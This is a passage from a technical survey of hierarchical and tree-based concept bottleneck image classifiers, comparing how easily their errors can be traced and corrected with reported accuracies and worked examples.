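*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces the last layer of an ordinary image classifier with a tree, called a neural-backed decision tree. The original layer has a row of weights for each class. To build the tree, the researchers joined the classes with the most similar weights, then the most similar groups, until all the classes were in one tree. At each branching, the model compares the image with the average weights of each group and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

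A classic decision tree follows only the most likely branch at each step, so it can't recover from an early mistake. Wan and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities along the path to each class and pick the class with the highest product. A confident decision near the bottom can then outweigh an uncertain one near the top. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, one such model reached 67.7% accuracy, about the same as the original network, compared with 64.4% when following only the most likely branch.

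These branchings had no concepts, so the researchers guessed their meanings using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and tested the guesses on pictures of unfamiliar classes. At a branching that seemed to separate animals from vehicles, 80% to 95% of the unfamiliar animals and vehicles took the expected branch. But one model classified most pictures of seashores as ships, apparently because of the water.

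Wan and colleagues also asked people to spot mistakes. Each respondent saw three images, one of them misclassified, along with the model's branch probabilities for all but the last step. They picked the misclassified image in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 of 600 when they saw class probabilities and maps of the influential pixels. Random guessing would be right about 200 times, so the tree helped only slightly, and much of the gap arose because people did worse than chance with the maps. About 37% of the tree's errors happened at the last step, which respondents couldn't see.

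### Giving each branching its own concepts

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, put concepts into a tree of this kind. (A simpler design by Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, has just two levels, one for broad classes and one for specific ones.) A concept flow model works in four steps:

1. CLIP, the image-text model, turns each training image into a row of 512 numbers called an embedding. The researchers average the embeddings within each class and cluster the averages into a tree. They then remove branchings that separate very similar groups, which leaves fewer branchings with more branches each. A language model names the groups.
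2. Each branching gets its own concepts. A language model writes phrases describing each class, and a branching can draw on the phrases for all the classes below it. The researchers drop phrases that contain a class name, along with near-duplicates, and keep those that contribute most to a sparse classifier.
3. For a new image, each concept's score is the CLIP similarity between the image and the phrase. At every branching, the model computes a weighted sum of the scores for each branch and converts the sums into probabilities.
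4. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class, then multiplies the result by a learned number for that class, the leaf bias b. The class with the highest result wins.

The conversion in step 3 uses the softmax function:

p(branch j) = exp(sⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/T)

Here sⱼ is the weighted sum for branch j, and k runs over all branches at that point. T is a learned number called the temperature, and a lower T makes the choice more decisive.

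For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the tree first separates animals from vehicles. Given a picture of a cat, the model used "facial markings" and "fur texture" to choose the animal branch. It then used "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to rule out frogs, birds and deer, and "sensory whiskers" to rule out dogs and horses. A flat model given the same picture also activated "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch, so they don't affect the choice between cat and dog.

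### Where two paths part

Suppose the model calls a cat a deer. To see which branching is responsible, take the logarithm of the deer's result divided by the cat's. The logarithm turns each product into a sum with one term per step. Both paths share the steps above the point where they part, so those terms cancel. What remains is

M = log(b_wrong / b_true) + Σ dᵢĉᵢ / T + (L_wrong − L_true).

M is again a margin, but measured in logarithms. The sum covers the concepts at the fork, where the paths split. Its symbols mean the same as before, except that dᵢ compares a concept's weights for two branches instead of two classes. L is the sum of the logarithms of a class's branch probabilities below the fork.

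The fork's term is linear because its two branch probabilities share a denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The fork therefore works like a flat linear model choosing between two classes, and the exact division of an error described earlier applies. An error in concept i's score contributes that error times dᵢ/T. Below the fork, the two paths run through different branchings with different denominators, so a concept's effect depends on the other scores. Dividing the error among the concepts there requires something like Shapley values.

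This example uses an invented tree and equal leaf biases. Cat and deer both belong to the animal branch, where cat is under pets and deer is under wild animals.

| Step | Cat | Deer | log(deer/cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pets or wild animals | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| Single class | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.118 |
| **Product** | **0.324** | **0.432** | **0.288** |

Deer wins because the fork adds 0.405 in its favour, while the last steps subtract only 0.118. If the fork has only these two branches, raising the probability of pets from 0.4 to 0.48 would change the answer to cat, even though wild animals would still be the more likely branch. Raising the probability of cat's last step would not change the answer, because even a probability of 1 would give cat a product of only 0.36.

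Suppose the probability of deer's last step had been 0.5 instead of 0.8. Deer's product would be 0.27, and cat would win with 0.324 even though its branch at the fork was less likely. If the picture shows a cat, that answer is right, so a less likely branch on the winning path is not always an error.

If the picture shows a deer, the answer is wrong, but the model favoured the correct branch at the fork, so the error occurred further down. Deer may have scored low at the last step because the model couldn't tell the deer from another wild animal, in which case the concept at fault may have nothing to do with cats.

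Training rewards only the final result for the true class, so it doesn't require every branching to favour the correct branch. When Wang and Paschke added a penalty for errors at individual branchings, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points on the three datasets they tested.

This calculation can't always trace an error entirely to concepts, because part of the margin comes from the leaf biases, which don't involve concepts. Removing these biases lowered accuracy on UCF-101, a set of video frames showing 101 human activities, from 85.4% to 81.7%.

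The other problem is that a CLIP similarity has no obvious true value. A person can tell whether a picture shows whisker pads, but not whether the similarity should have been 0.20 or 0.25. If dᵢ/T were −10, that 0.05 difference would change the margin by 0.5, more than the example's entire margin of 0.288.

### Accuracy and the number of concepts

Wang and Paschke compared their model with the flat one from *Language in a Bottle*. Both models chose the same total number of concepts from the same candidates. Each tree had four branchings. The "no concepts" column gives results for a linear classifier that works directly on CLIP's image embeddings.

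| Dataset | Total concepts | Accuracy: tree | Flat | No concepts | Effective concepts: tree | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 91.59% | 90.93% | 94.59% | 6.9 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 72.29% | 70.98% | 77.53% | 55.0 | 184.3 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 84.60% | 84.62% | 95.00% | 45.8 | 190.6 |
| CUB | 400 | 65.68% | 65.13% | 71.68% | 109.3 | 357.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 70.79% | 69.86% | 75.25% | 92.1 | 369.4 |

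The tree was as accurate as the flat model or slightly more accurate in every comparison, and it used far fewer effective concepts (the average number of concepts that take part in predicting a class). On ImageNet, with 1,000 concepts and five branchings, both models reached about 72.9% accuracy, but the tree used 339 effective concepts compared with 868 for the flat model.

The tree's count of 6.9 concepts on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret. Sixty concepts over four branchings is about 15 per branching, so a path through two or three branchings would seem to involve many more than seven. Wang and Paschke don't explain the difference. On the bird dataset CUB, even the reported 109 concepts are far more than a person could check by hand.

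The flat model in the table was also trained without an incentive to use few concepts. In an appendix, Wang and Paschke penalised extra concepts in their own tree model and in Post-hoc CBM, a flat design that also takes its concept scores from CLIP. On CIFAR-10, with five effective concepts, the tree's accuracy was 90.66% and Post-hoc CBM's was 85.85%. With three, the figures were 90.61% and 84.41%.

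This comparison is fairer, but it covers only one easy dataset and one flat design. Other flat models may lose less accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues tested their flat model, VLG-CBM, on CIFAR-10 and found 88.55% accuracy with five effective concepts, almost the same as its average of 88.63% over limits from 5 to 30. They used a different image network, so these figures can't be compared directly with the tree's.

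### Random words in place of concepts

A tree that bases each decision on a few concepts might also allow less leakage. Wang and Paschke tested this by replacing the concepts with random phrases.

Yan, Wang and colleagues introduced the test in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023). They made phrases from one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 such phrases, a bird classifier was as accurate as with 512 descriptions written by GPT-3. With 64, it did much worse. They suggest that CLIP places random phrases in nearly unrelated directions, so 512 of them preserve almost everything in the 512-number embedding. Srivastava and colleagues later proved a similar result for random mixtures of features.

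Wang and Paschke summarise the test in a score called semantic improvement over random concepts:

improvement = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random phrases) / accuracy with random phrases

On CIFAR-10, the tree's score is (91.59 − 76.46) / 76.46, or about 19.8%.

| Dataset | Flat: accuracy with random phrases | Flat: improvement | Tree: accuracy with random phrases | Tree: improvement |
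|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 1.9% | 76.46% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 3.6% | 62.00% | 16.6% |
| UCF-101 | 79.15% | 6.9% | 72.76% | 16.3% |
| CUB | 52.23% | 24.7% | 47.08% | 39.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78% | 1.6% | 64.89% | 9.1% |

Random phrases did worse in the tree than in the flat model on every dataset. Wang and Paschke's explanation is that each branching has to separate its groups using only its own phrases. If a flat model needs about d random phrases to keep the classes separable, where d is the length of the embedding, a tree with m branchings needs about d at each, or m × d in total.

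The experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, a tree with 32 random phrases at each of its four branchings reached 86.3% accuracy, and a flat model with 32 in all reached 85.5%. With 128 random phrases per branching, or 512 in total, the tree reached 90.4%. The protection therefore depends on having few concepts per branching. A penalty on extra concepts also lowered the flat model's accuracy with random phrases, so other methods can produce this effect without a tree.

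A high improvement score doesn't prove that the real concepts represent what their names describe, because the score also rises when random phrases do badly or when the real concepts are carefully selected. When Wang and Paschke picked real concepts at random from the candidates, the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.25%, compared with 92.26% for their usual selection method in the same experiment. If the random phrases weren't selected this way, as the description of the method suggests, only about 5 of the roughly 16 points between random phrases and selected concepts came from using real concepts, and the other 11 came from choosing them well. On CUB, the same calculation gives about 10 points for using real concepts and 8 for choosing them well.

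The tree also separates the names of concepts more cleanly than the information in their scores. Every score comes from the embedding of the whole image, so the score for "whisker pads" can still contain information about the background.

### The cost of a deeper tree

Adding branchings makes each decision smaller, with fewer concepts to check, but lowers accuracy if the total number of concepts stays the same. With 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.4% with one branching, 71.9% with four and 54.1% with nine, the most that a tree of ten classes can have. Accuracy also fell with depth with real concepts. Each branching uses fewer concepts, and errors build up along the path.

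The tree structure itself barely reduces accuracy. When Wang and Paschke let each branching use the image embedding instead of concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.67%, compared with 94.75% for the linear classifier. The loss in deep trees therefore comes mainly from having too few concepts at each branching. They treat the amount of pruning as a setting to tune for each task.

Good accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible groups. A tree that grouped the CIFAR-10 classes at random was 90.8% accurate, only 1.4 points below the one built from image embeddings. A user could still trace an error in the random tree to a fork, but would have little idea what the choice there meant. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, random grouping reduced accuracy much more, from 71.2% to 60.4%.

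### Decision paths for real pictures

Wang and Paschke argue that the tree makes errors easier to trace, but they support this with examples, only one of which shows an error. In that example, a TinyImageNet picture is misclassified, and the two classes confused are "parking meter" and "reel". The paper contradicts itself about which was the true label, but the published path ends at "reel", which fits a parking meter mistaken for a reel.

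| Branch taken | Probability | Most active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and structures | 100.00% | rows of stop knobs, series of tall vertical piers, waist-level fit |
| Everyday objects and apparel | 69.24% | tactical utility belt, graduated fluid chamber, side-tied bottom strings |
| Reel | 99.21% | designed for manual operation, stick extending lengthwise, tapered cooking depth |

At the second step, the other 30.76% went to "structures and vehicles". Wang and Paschke read this uncertainty as a warning sign, since the path probabilities in their three correct examples from the same set were all above 98%. The calculation above also shows that, if parking meters belong under "structures and vehicles", this step determined the error, leaf biases aside. Their path probability could not have exceeded 0.308 even if every later step had been certain, compared with 0.687 for the reel.

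The concepts at the fork don't explain why the model took the wrong branch. A utility belt, a fluid chamber and side-tied strings have no clear connection to either object. The list also shows the most active concepts, not the ones that most favoured the wrong branch over the right one. The path narrows the error down to one fork but doesn't identify anything there for the user to correct.

A strange concept isn't a reliable sign of a mistake either. For a correctly classified picture of bowling, the active concepts included "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards. For a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, they included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool", the latter possibly because of the word "clean". For a belted kingfisher, the model activated "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture didn't have. Wang and Paschke attribute such errors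 to CLIP, which matches a phrase to the whole image rather than to a particular region. They expect the problem to be worse for medical and satellite images, which look unlike most pictures on the web.

The tree is also fixed, with exactly one path to each class, and Wang and Paschke acknowledge that some tasks have overlapping categories or no natural hierarchy. Even for ordinary objects, the groups may not match the mistakes a model makes. Wan and colleagues point out that a bird can look more like a plane than like a cat, because birds and planes both appear against the sky. In a tree that first separates animals from vehicles, the paths to bird and plane share no steps that would cancel when a model confuses the two, so the fault could lie at any branching on either path.

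## How does a hierarchy of concepts locate an error?

A concept hierarchy arranges the concepts themselves, rather than the possible answers as a class hierarchy does, so that some concepts are inputs, parts or subtypes of others. Three wrong concepts that would look like separate mistakes in a flat list may all follow from one of them, and a user who corrects that concept can repair the others too. The same links can also spread a mistake, including one the user makes, to concepts that were right before.

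### One mistake, three wrong concepts

Suppose a model compares two scans of a brain tumour using three concepts. One is the percentage change in the tumour's volume, and the other two are yes-or-no flags that follow from it, "grown by at least 40%" and "shrunk by at least 65%". The label predictor uses only the flags to choose between "responding to treatment" and "progressing". The tumour has grown by 50%, but the model estimates that it has shrunk by 70%. With invented weights, the margin in favour of the wrong answer, "responding", is 0.5 − 2 × grown + 2 × shrunk.

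| | Volume change | Grown | Shrunk | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | +50% | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Model's values | −70% | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only "grown" corrected | −70% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only "shrunk" corrected | −70% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Volume change corrected | +50% | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |

All three concepts are wrong because the model made one mistake, in the volume change. The formula for dividing an error gives each flag a share of 2 and the volume change a share of 0, because the label predictor doesn't use the volume change directly. These shares are exact, but they assign the error to the consequences of the mistake instead of its source. Correcting either flag alone leaves the answer wrong, and correcting only "grown" leaves the tumour described as having both grown and shrunk. Correcting the volume change fixes both flags and the answer.

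A wrong correction spreads the same way. If the model had estimated the change correctly and a user replaced that estimate with −70%, both flags would flip and the margin would rise from −1.5 to 2.5.

How safely a user can reason backwards from a wrong concept depends on where the links between concepts come from. In this example, definitions fix the links, so a wrong flag always means a wrong volume change. A wrong volume change can still produce the right flags, since changes of +45% and +90% produce the same ones. If a model learns its links from data, a flag can be wrong even when the volume change is right, so a user has to check both concepts and the link between them.

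### From tumour volumes to a diagnosis

The brain-tumour model in *TRACE* uses a longer chain of this kind. It sorts patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, into the four categories of a clinical standard called RANO 2.0: complete response, partial response, stable disease and progressive disease.

1. A neural network estimates the tumour's size on an earlier and a later MRI scan. It estimates the volume of the tissue that takes up contrast dye (enhancing tumour) and of the tissue that doesn't. It also estimates an older measure, SPD, which multiplies the two largest perpendicular diameters on one slice.
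2. Formulas turn each pair of measurements into a percentage change, 100 × (later − earlier) / earlier.
3. Thresholds turn the changes into flags. Growth of 40% in volume or 25% in SPD sets a progression flag, and shrinkage of 65% or 50% sets a response flag. The volume flags also require an earlier volume of at least 0.5 cm³, because tiny starting volumes give unstable percentages.
4. A small neural network predicts the category from all of these. It also uses the time between the scans and a flag for new lesions, which the model receives as inputs.

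Clinical definitions fix the second and third steps, while the model learns the first and last. The last step also receives a vector for each measurement, and the researchers acknowledge that these vectors may carry more information than the measurements themselves.

This model classified a patient with progressive disease as a complete response until the researchers corrected the enhancing volume on the earlier scan, which the model had underestimated, and the non-enhancing volume on the later scan. The formulas then recalculated the percentage changes and flags, which changed the classification.

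The first correction is puzzling because a larger earlier volume makes the later growth look smaller, which would normally count against progression. The correction could count in favour of progression if the original estimate was below 0.5 cm³, which would have kept the growth flag off. The second correction may have mattered more, since it alters the percentage change in non-enhancing tumour, the concept with the largest average effect on the model's output.

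The researchers tested the model on 361 pairs of scans from a dataset of 91 patients. They divided the patients into five groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other four. The table gives the macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect. This score combines precision and recall for each of the four categories and averages the results.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| *TRACE* | 0.477 |
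| Three published models without concepts | 0.500 to 0.616 |
| Concept model that discovers its own concepts | 0.254 |
| Clinical thresholds applied to the true measurements | 0.346 |
| Clinical thresholds applied to the predicted measurements | 0.238 |

*TRACE*'s score ranged from 0.359 to 0.696 across the five groups, mostly because complete and partial responses are rare. The scores are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers kept the version of each model that did best on the patients it was tested on. *TRACE* averaged 0.709 on the simpler question of whether the disease was progressing.

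The fourth row matters most for tracing errors. Even with perfect measurements, the thresholds missed 41% of the progressing cases and all 26 complete responses. The researchers suggest that the doctors who assigned the categories also considered factors that are not among the concepts, such as steroid use and the patient's general condition. A user could therefore find every measurement correct and still not know why the answer was wrong.

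The researchers also replaced the linked concepts with a flat list, but only on the group where the full model did best. The score there fell from 0.696 to 0.355. The flat version also lacked the new-lesion flag and the time between scans, so removing the links can't account for the whole drop. When the researchers kept the links but made the model learn the percentage changes and flags instead of calculating them, the score was 0.321.

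### Correcting half of a cancelling error

In a chain of calculations, correcting a real mistake can make later concepts wrong. Suppose, with invented volumes, that the model underestimates a tumour on both scans by the same proportion:

| | Earlier volume | Later volume | Change | Growth flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 cm³ | 15 cm³ | +50% | on |
| Model's values | 6 cm³ | 9 cm³ | +50% | on |
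| Only the earlier volume corrected | 10 cm³ | 9 cm³ | −10% | off |

The two errors cancelled, so the model got the percentage change and the flag right. If a user corrects only the earlier volume, both become wrong.

Something similar may have happened when *TRACE* replaced predicted concepts with true values in random order. After more than two corrections, the score fell below that of the uncorrected model. It averaged 0.392 over one to eight corrections, compared with 0.477 without any. *TRACE* attributes this to inconsistencies between measurements, percentages and flags when only some of them are right.

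Correcting the most useful concepts first gave an average score of 0.576, but finding that order required the true categories. In a second run, reported in the paper's appendix, the score stayed at 0.481 through six corrections in the supposedly best order and fell to 0.392 in random order. Well-chosen corrections therefore helped in only one of the two runs, while random corrections lowered the score in both.

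The flags show how errors pass through exact rules. The SPD progression flag was right only 39.9% of the time. Since a formula computes it from the SPD estimates, the fault must lie in those estimates. The earlier scan is the first place to look, because the average error there was about twice as large as on the later scan. The volume progression flag was right 99.0% of the time, even though the estimates of earlier enhancing volume were off by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. An error changes the flag only if it moves the result across the threshold. The volumes were also easier to estimate, because the network received outlines of the tumour as input and the true volumes were calculated from the same outlines.

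### Parts, attributes and image regions

No formula links an elephant to its tusks. Two earlier designs, both from 2024, used lists of parts and attributes instead.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024) presents a model designed to prevent errors that spread from a broad concept to its details. A model that judges every concept from the whole image may recognise an elephant and then report tusks that the picture doesn't show. The paper's model looks for broad concepts in the whole image and for attributes in small patches. An attribute counts only if a patch appears to show it and it is on the fixed list of attributes for an active broad concept. The model learns which concepts to activate. On CUB, linking the two levels raised the accuracy of the patch-based predictions from 59.6% to 73.2%.

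The link can also cause a different error. If the model misses the elephant, it can't use the tusks, however clearly a patch shows them, unless another active concept also includes tusks. A user would notice the missing tusks, but the error would have started with the missed elephant. Such misses may be rare, because a concept counts as active at a probability of just 5%, but this low threshold also leaves a long list to inspect. The broad concepts for CUB are the names of its 200 species, and about half are active for an average photograph.

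SupCBM, which Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, pairs parts with descriptions, such as "beak" with "pointed". A language model proposes the pairs for each class, and a fixed table of 0s and 1s records which pairs belong to which class. A class's score is the sum of its pairs' scores, so the margin between two classes depends only on the pairs that belong to one and not the other. This makes it very simple to divide an error among the pairs. But a part has no score of its own, so the hierarchy organises the list of pairs but can't be used to trace an error from a part to a description. Training also labels each image only with concepts from its true class, the same shortcut that let VLG-CBM do well with random words.

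### Finding sub-concepts without extra labels

Lists like these require somebody, or a language model, to name the details in advance. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, look for them inside a trained model. They start with a concept embedding model. Their idea is that its vector for "contains vegetables" may differ between pictures of onions and pictures of carrots, even if nobody labelled either vegetable. Their method, Concept Splitting, works as follows:

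1. Train a concept embedding model on the broad concepts.
2. Collect the vectors it produces for one concept, such as "contains vegetables", and separate the images where it gives the concept a probability above 0.5 from the rest.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group to break its vectors down into features.
4. Treat each feature as a possible sub-concept. Label an image "yes" if the feature is active and "no" otherwise.
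5. Look at the images that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it means.
6. Train a new model, a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM), on the original labels and the new ones.

Sub-concepts from the first group, such as "contains onions", can be present only if the parent is present, and those from the second group only if it is absent. Concept Splitting determines which parent each sub-concept belongs to, and the final model learns to detect the sub-concepts.

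An error can enter in the second step, because the method uses the first model's predictions to separate the images. If that model misses the parent concept, "vegetables", in a picture of onions, the method puts the picture in the wrong group and trains the child concept, "onions", with a false "no" label.

In the finished model, errors can travel in both directions. The model first computes a preliminary vector for the parent and derives the sub-concepts from it. It then calculates the parent's probability from the sub-concepts:

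p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that require the parent to be present, and p⁻ is the highest among those that require it to be absent. Suppose a picture shows onions, but the model gives "onions" only 0.3, "carrots" 0.1 and a sub-concept of "no vegetables" 0.6. The probability of vegetables is then ½ (0.3 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.35, so the model predicts that there are none. The user sees the wrong prediction for the parent, but the cause could be a failure to recognise onions or a poor preliminary vector that affected all the sub-concepts.

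### Confirming onions removes the carrots

If a user marks a sub-concept as absent, a HiCEM sets its probability to 0. If the user marks it as present, the HiCEM sets its probability to 1, makes the parent present, and sets the probabilities of all the other sub-concepts in the group to 0.

The last part of this rule can cause errors. If a kitchen has both onions and carrots, confirming the onions marks the carrots as absent in the label predictor's input. Confirming the carrots next would mark the onions as absent. This case is realistic because the researchers' own test images, computer-generated kitchens called PseudoKitchens, often contain several vegetables from the same group.

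To test corrections, Hill and colleagues withheld some human-labelled concepts, matched them to the discovered ones, and then supplied their true values. They required an AUC above 0.7 for a match and left unmatched discovered concepts out of the test. Correcting the matched concepts generally raised accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. When they trained the same architecture without sub-concept labels, corrections could reduce accuracy.

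They also gave an ordinary concept embedding model the same sub-concepts in a flat list. This flat model detected them as well as the hierarchical model did, with average AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on five datasets. Corrections helped the hierarchical model more on CUB and PseudoKitchens. On CUB, however, it started at 74% accuracy against the flat model's 79%, so it had more errors to fix.

The names of discovered concepts are less certain than those of annotated ones. In a study with 20 participants, CLIP automatically named the sub-concepts of ImageNet concepts. Participants accepted 67.9% of the named sub-concepts as examples of the parent concept or as the same thing. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. A user who corrects a concept based on its name may therefore be changing something else.

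A follow-up, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), adds a third level, so that "fruit" can contain "apple" and "apple" can contain "red apple". Each autoencoder feature gets its own smaller set of features, which can be active only when the original feature is. In new kitchen images where some recipes require a particular variety of apple, potato or pepper, the average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. The model's final accuracy was at most about one percentage point below that of the two-level version.

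Corrections were less reliable, and some lowered accuracy, especially on the kitchen images. Hill and colleagues suspect that the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased. That would fit how the test works, because if a discovered concept only roughly matches "red apple", inserting the true value for "red apple" can be a wrong correction, and its effect spreads to the parent concept.

This version also calculates a parent's probability directly from the parent's preliminary vectors instead of from its sub-concepts. Failing to detect an onion therefore no longer lowers the probability of vegetables, though it still affects the vector that the label predictor receives.

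### General and specific concepts

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) takes the links between concepts from the positions of words in an existing image-text model, so nobody has to list the links and the method doesn't have to train them. The image-text model places words and images in hyperbolic space, where the amount of room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with distance from the root. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre, and specific ones such as "dog" lie further out.

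Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and general concepts have wider cones. A concept is active if the image lies inside its cone or close enough to it:

activation = max(0, η − φ/ω)

The angle φ measures how far the image is from the cone's axis, ω is the angle from the axis to the cone's edge, and η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1.5, an image halfway between the axis and the edge gets an activation of 1. An image outside the cone still gets a positive activation if φ is less than 1.5 times ω.

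The same geometry determines how a correction spreads. If a user switches off "animal", the model also switches off "dog" and every other concept that lies close enough to the axis of the animal cone. The researchers set this maximum distance using 10,000 pairs of general and specific words from WordNet, and it depends on how general the parent concept is. A single correction can therefore remove a whole branch of false concepts, but it also removes true ones if the user is wrong about "animal" or if an unrelated concept happens to lie in its cone.

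To test this, the researchers took misclassified images and gradually reduced the activation of a concept that contributed to the error. Confidence in the wrong answer fell faster in the hyperbolic model than in a flat label-free model with the same average number of active concepts. When a simulated expert chose an influential concept that was absent from the image, the hyperbolic model changed to the right answer for 19% more images than the flat model did. Reducing randomly chosen concepts had almost no effect on either model.

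These results suggest that corrections have a larger effect in the hyperbolic model, but not that they are more precise. A steeper fall is expected because one correction can reduce many concepts at once in the hyperbolic model, but only one in the flat model. The test also doesn't measure how often a correction that spread to other concepts removed one that was really in the picture.

The researchers then gave the flat model links from WordNet and found no benefit. But WordNet contains only 101 of the 613 concepts for the CIFAR-100 images, and it has no narrower concepts under any of those that contributed most to the errors. The flat model had almost no links to use, so this comparison can't show whether learned links work better than a good fixed hierarchy.

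The learned hierarchy is also far from complete. If "school" is active, "building" should be too. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured how often an active specific concept had an active parent, using pairs checked against WordNet:

| Strictness | Scenes: flat | Scenes: hyperbolic | ImageNet: flat | ImageNet: hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest (η = 1.5) | 63% | 84% | 59% | 75% |
| Strictest (η = 1.2) | 8% | 17% | 16% | 33% |

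The hyperbolic model did better throughout, but at the strictest setting most active concepts still had an inactive parent. A user who searched from the top down, opening only the branches whose general concept was active, would miss most of the active concepts below.

Some tasks also have little hierarchy to use. On CUB, with the dataset's own attributes as concepts, the hyperbolic model reached at most 45.3% accuracy, compared with 41.8% for a flat model whose image-text network was trained on the same data. The researchers point out that bird species differ in local details, such as a spotted wing, that are not more specific versions of one another.

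## Is an error easier to locate in a hierarchical model than in a flat one?

Nobody appears to have directly compared how quickly people or automatic methods find the same faults in a flat model and a hierarchical one. The case for hierarchy relies on counts of the concepts a user would have to check, simulated corrections, and user studies of other questions. A class hierarchy gives the user clearly fewer concepts to check than a flat model that uses every concept for every class, but often more than a flat model that uses only a few concepts per class.

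### How many concepts there are to check

Suppose a tree sorts images into 64 classes through three levels of four-way branchings. It has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 branchings. If each branching has ten concepts, the model has 210, and the path to any one class uses 30. In Wang and Paschke's general formula, a path of ℓ steps uses at most ℓR/m concepts when R concepts are spread evenly over m branchings, which here gives 3 × 210/21 = 30.

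To trace an error in a hierarchical model, a user only has to check where the paths to the predicted and true classes split and the branchings below that point, because the steps before the split are common to both paths and cancel out.

| Where the two paths part | Branchings to check | Concepts to check |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | 5 | 50 |
| Second level | 3 | 30 |
| Last level | 1 | 10 |

In a dense flat model, all 210 concepts can affect the margin between any two classes. Tracing an error through the tree means checking fewer than a quarter as many concepts, even in the worst case.

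But a flat model can be sparse. If each class has nonzero weights for only ten concepts, at most 20 can affect the margin between two classes, however different the classes are. The tree then has the advantage only when the two classes' paths split at the last level. Making the tree sparse too would help at the fork, where a user would have at most six concepts to check if each branch used three of its ten. It might not help below the fork, because a branch's probability there depends on the totals of all four branches, so all ten concepts could still matter.

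Ten concepts per branching is also optimistic. In Wang and Paschke's tree for CUB, an average branching has about 100 concepts and 50 branches.

Wang and Paschke also argue that a penalty on extra concepts can't stop a flat model from using concepts that belong to unrelated classes, such as the "side doors" in their cat example. They expect the tree to make it easier to identify which distinction caused an error, but their only evidence is the parking-meter example described earlier.

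### The cost of depth

Each level added to a hierarchical model is another place where it can make an error. If a model makes three independent choices and each is 95% reliable, all three are right 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each choice would have to be about 98.3% reliable. This calculation applies only to models that commit to one branch at each level, not to those that multiply probabilities along the path.

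*Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) gives real figures for a three-level hierarchy, although the system is not a concept bottleneck model.

| Test set | Right at level 1 | Right at level 2 | Right at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 96.95% | 95.31% | 90.44% |
| Hard cases | 84.77% | 72.97% | 58.29% |

In a tree, an answer that is right at one level must also be right at every level above it, so the difference in accuracy between neighbouring levels shows how many errors began at the lower one. Among the hard cases, 37% of errors began at the first level, 28% at the second and 35% at the third. Among the easy cases, the shares were 32%, 17% and 51%.

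If errors in the 64-class tree were divided in the same way, a user would have to check an average of 30 concepts for the hard cases and 26 for the easy ones. With the sparse flat model, the user has to check at most 20. The tree's average would fall below 20 only if more than half of the errors began at the last level.

The concepts at the top of the tree may also be the hardest to check. Xie and colleagues leave categories as broad as "animal" out of their hierarchy because their defining features, such as being alive or breathing, are hard to see in a picture. In Wang and Paschke's weightlifting example, the misplaced concept "standing musician posture" came from the top step, while the last step activated "weight plates visible on barbell". A user tracing an error that began at the top therefore has the most concepts to check, and some of them may make little sense.

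### Two levels of concepts and classes

Xie and colleagues' model, HIL-CBM, arranges both classes and concepts in two-level hierarchies. The language model GPT-4 groups the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 broad classes and the 200 CUB species into 70. A language model also supplies separate concepts for each level. For example, "has four legs" might help identify a dog, while "black and white fur" might help identify a border collie.

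An image network feeds two concept layers, one general and one specific, and each layer has its own sparse linear label predictor. To connect the two levels, training also encourages both layers to respond to the same region of the image and penalises incompatible pairs of predicted labels, such as "cat" and "golden retriever".

These connections exist only in training, so the general concepts have no effect on the specific answer when the model classifies a new image. A user who wants to know why the model confused two breeds of dog has to compare the breeds' specific concepts, just as in a flat model. The user can also check the specific answer against the broad one.

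The table compares HIL-CBM with the flat label-free model, using the same image networks. Places365 is a set of photographs of scenes.

| Dataset | Flat model | Flat model with as many concepts as HIL-CBM | HIL-CBM, specific classes | HIL-CBM, broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | not tested | 69.50% | 73.55% |
| CUB | 74.31% | 74.39% | 75.35% | 83.08% |
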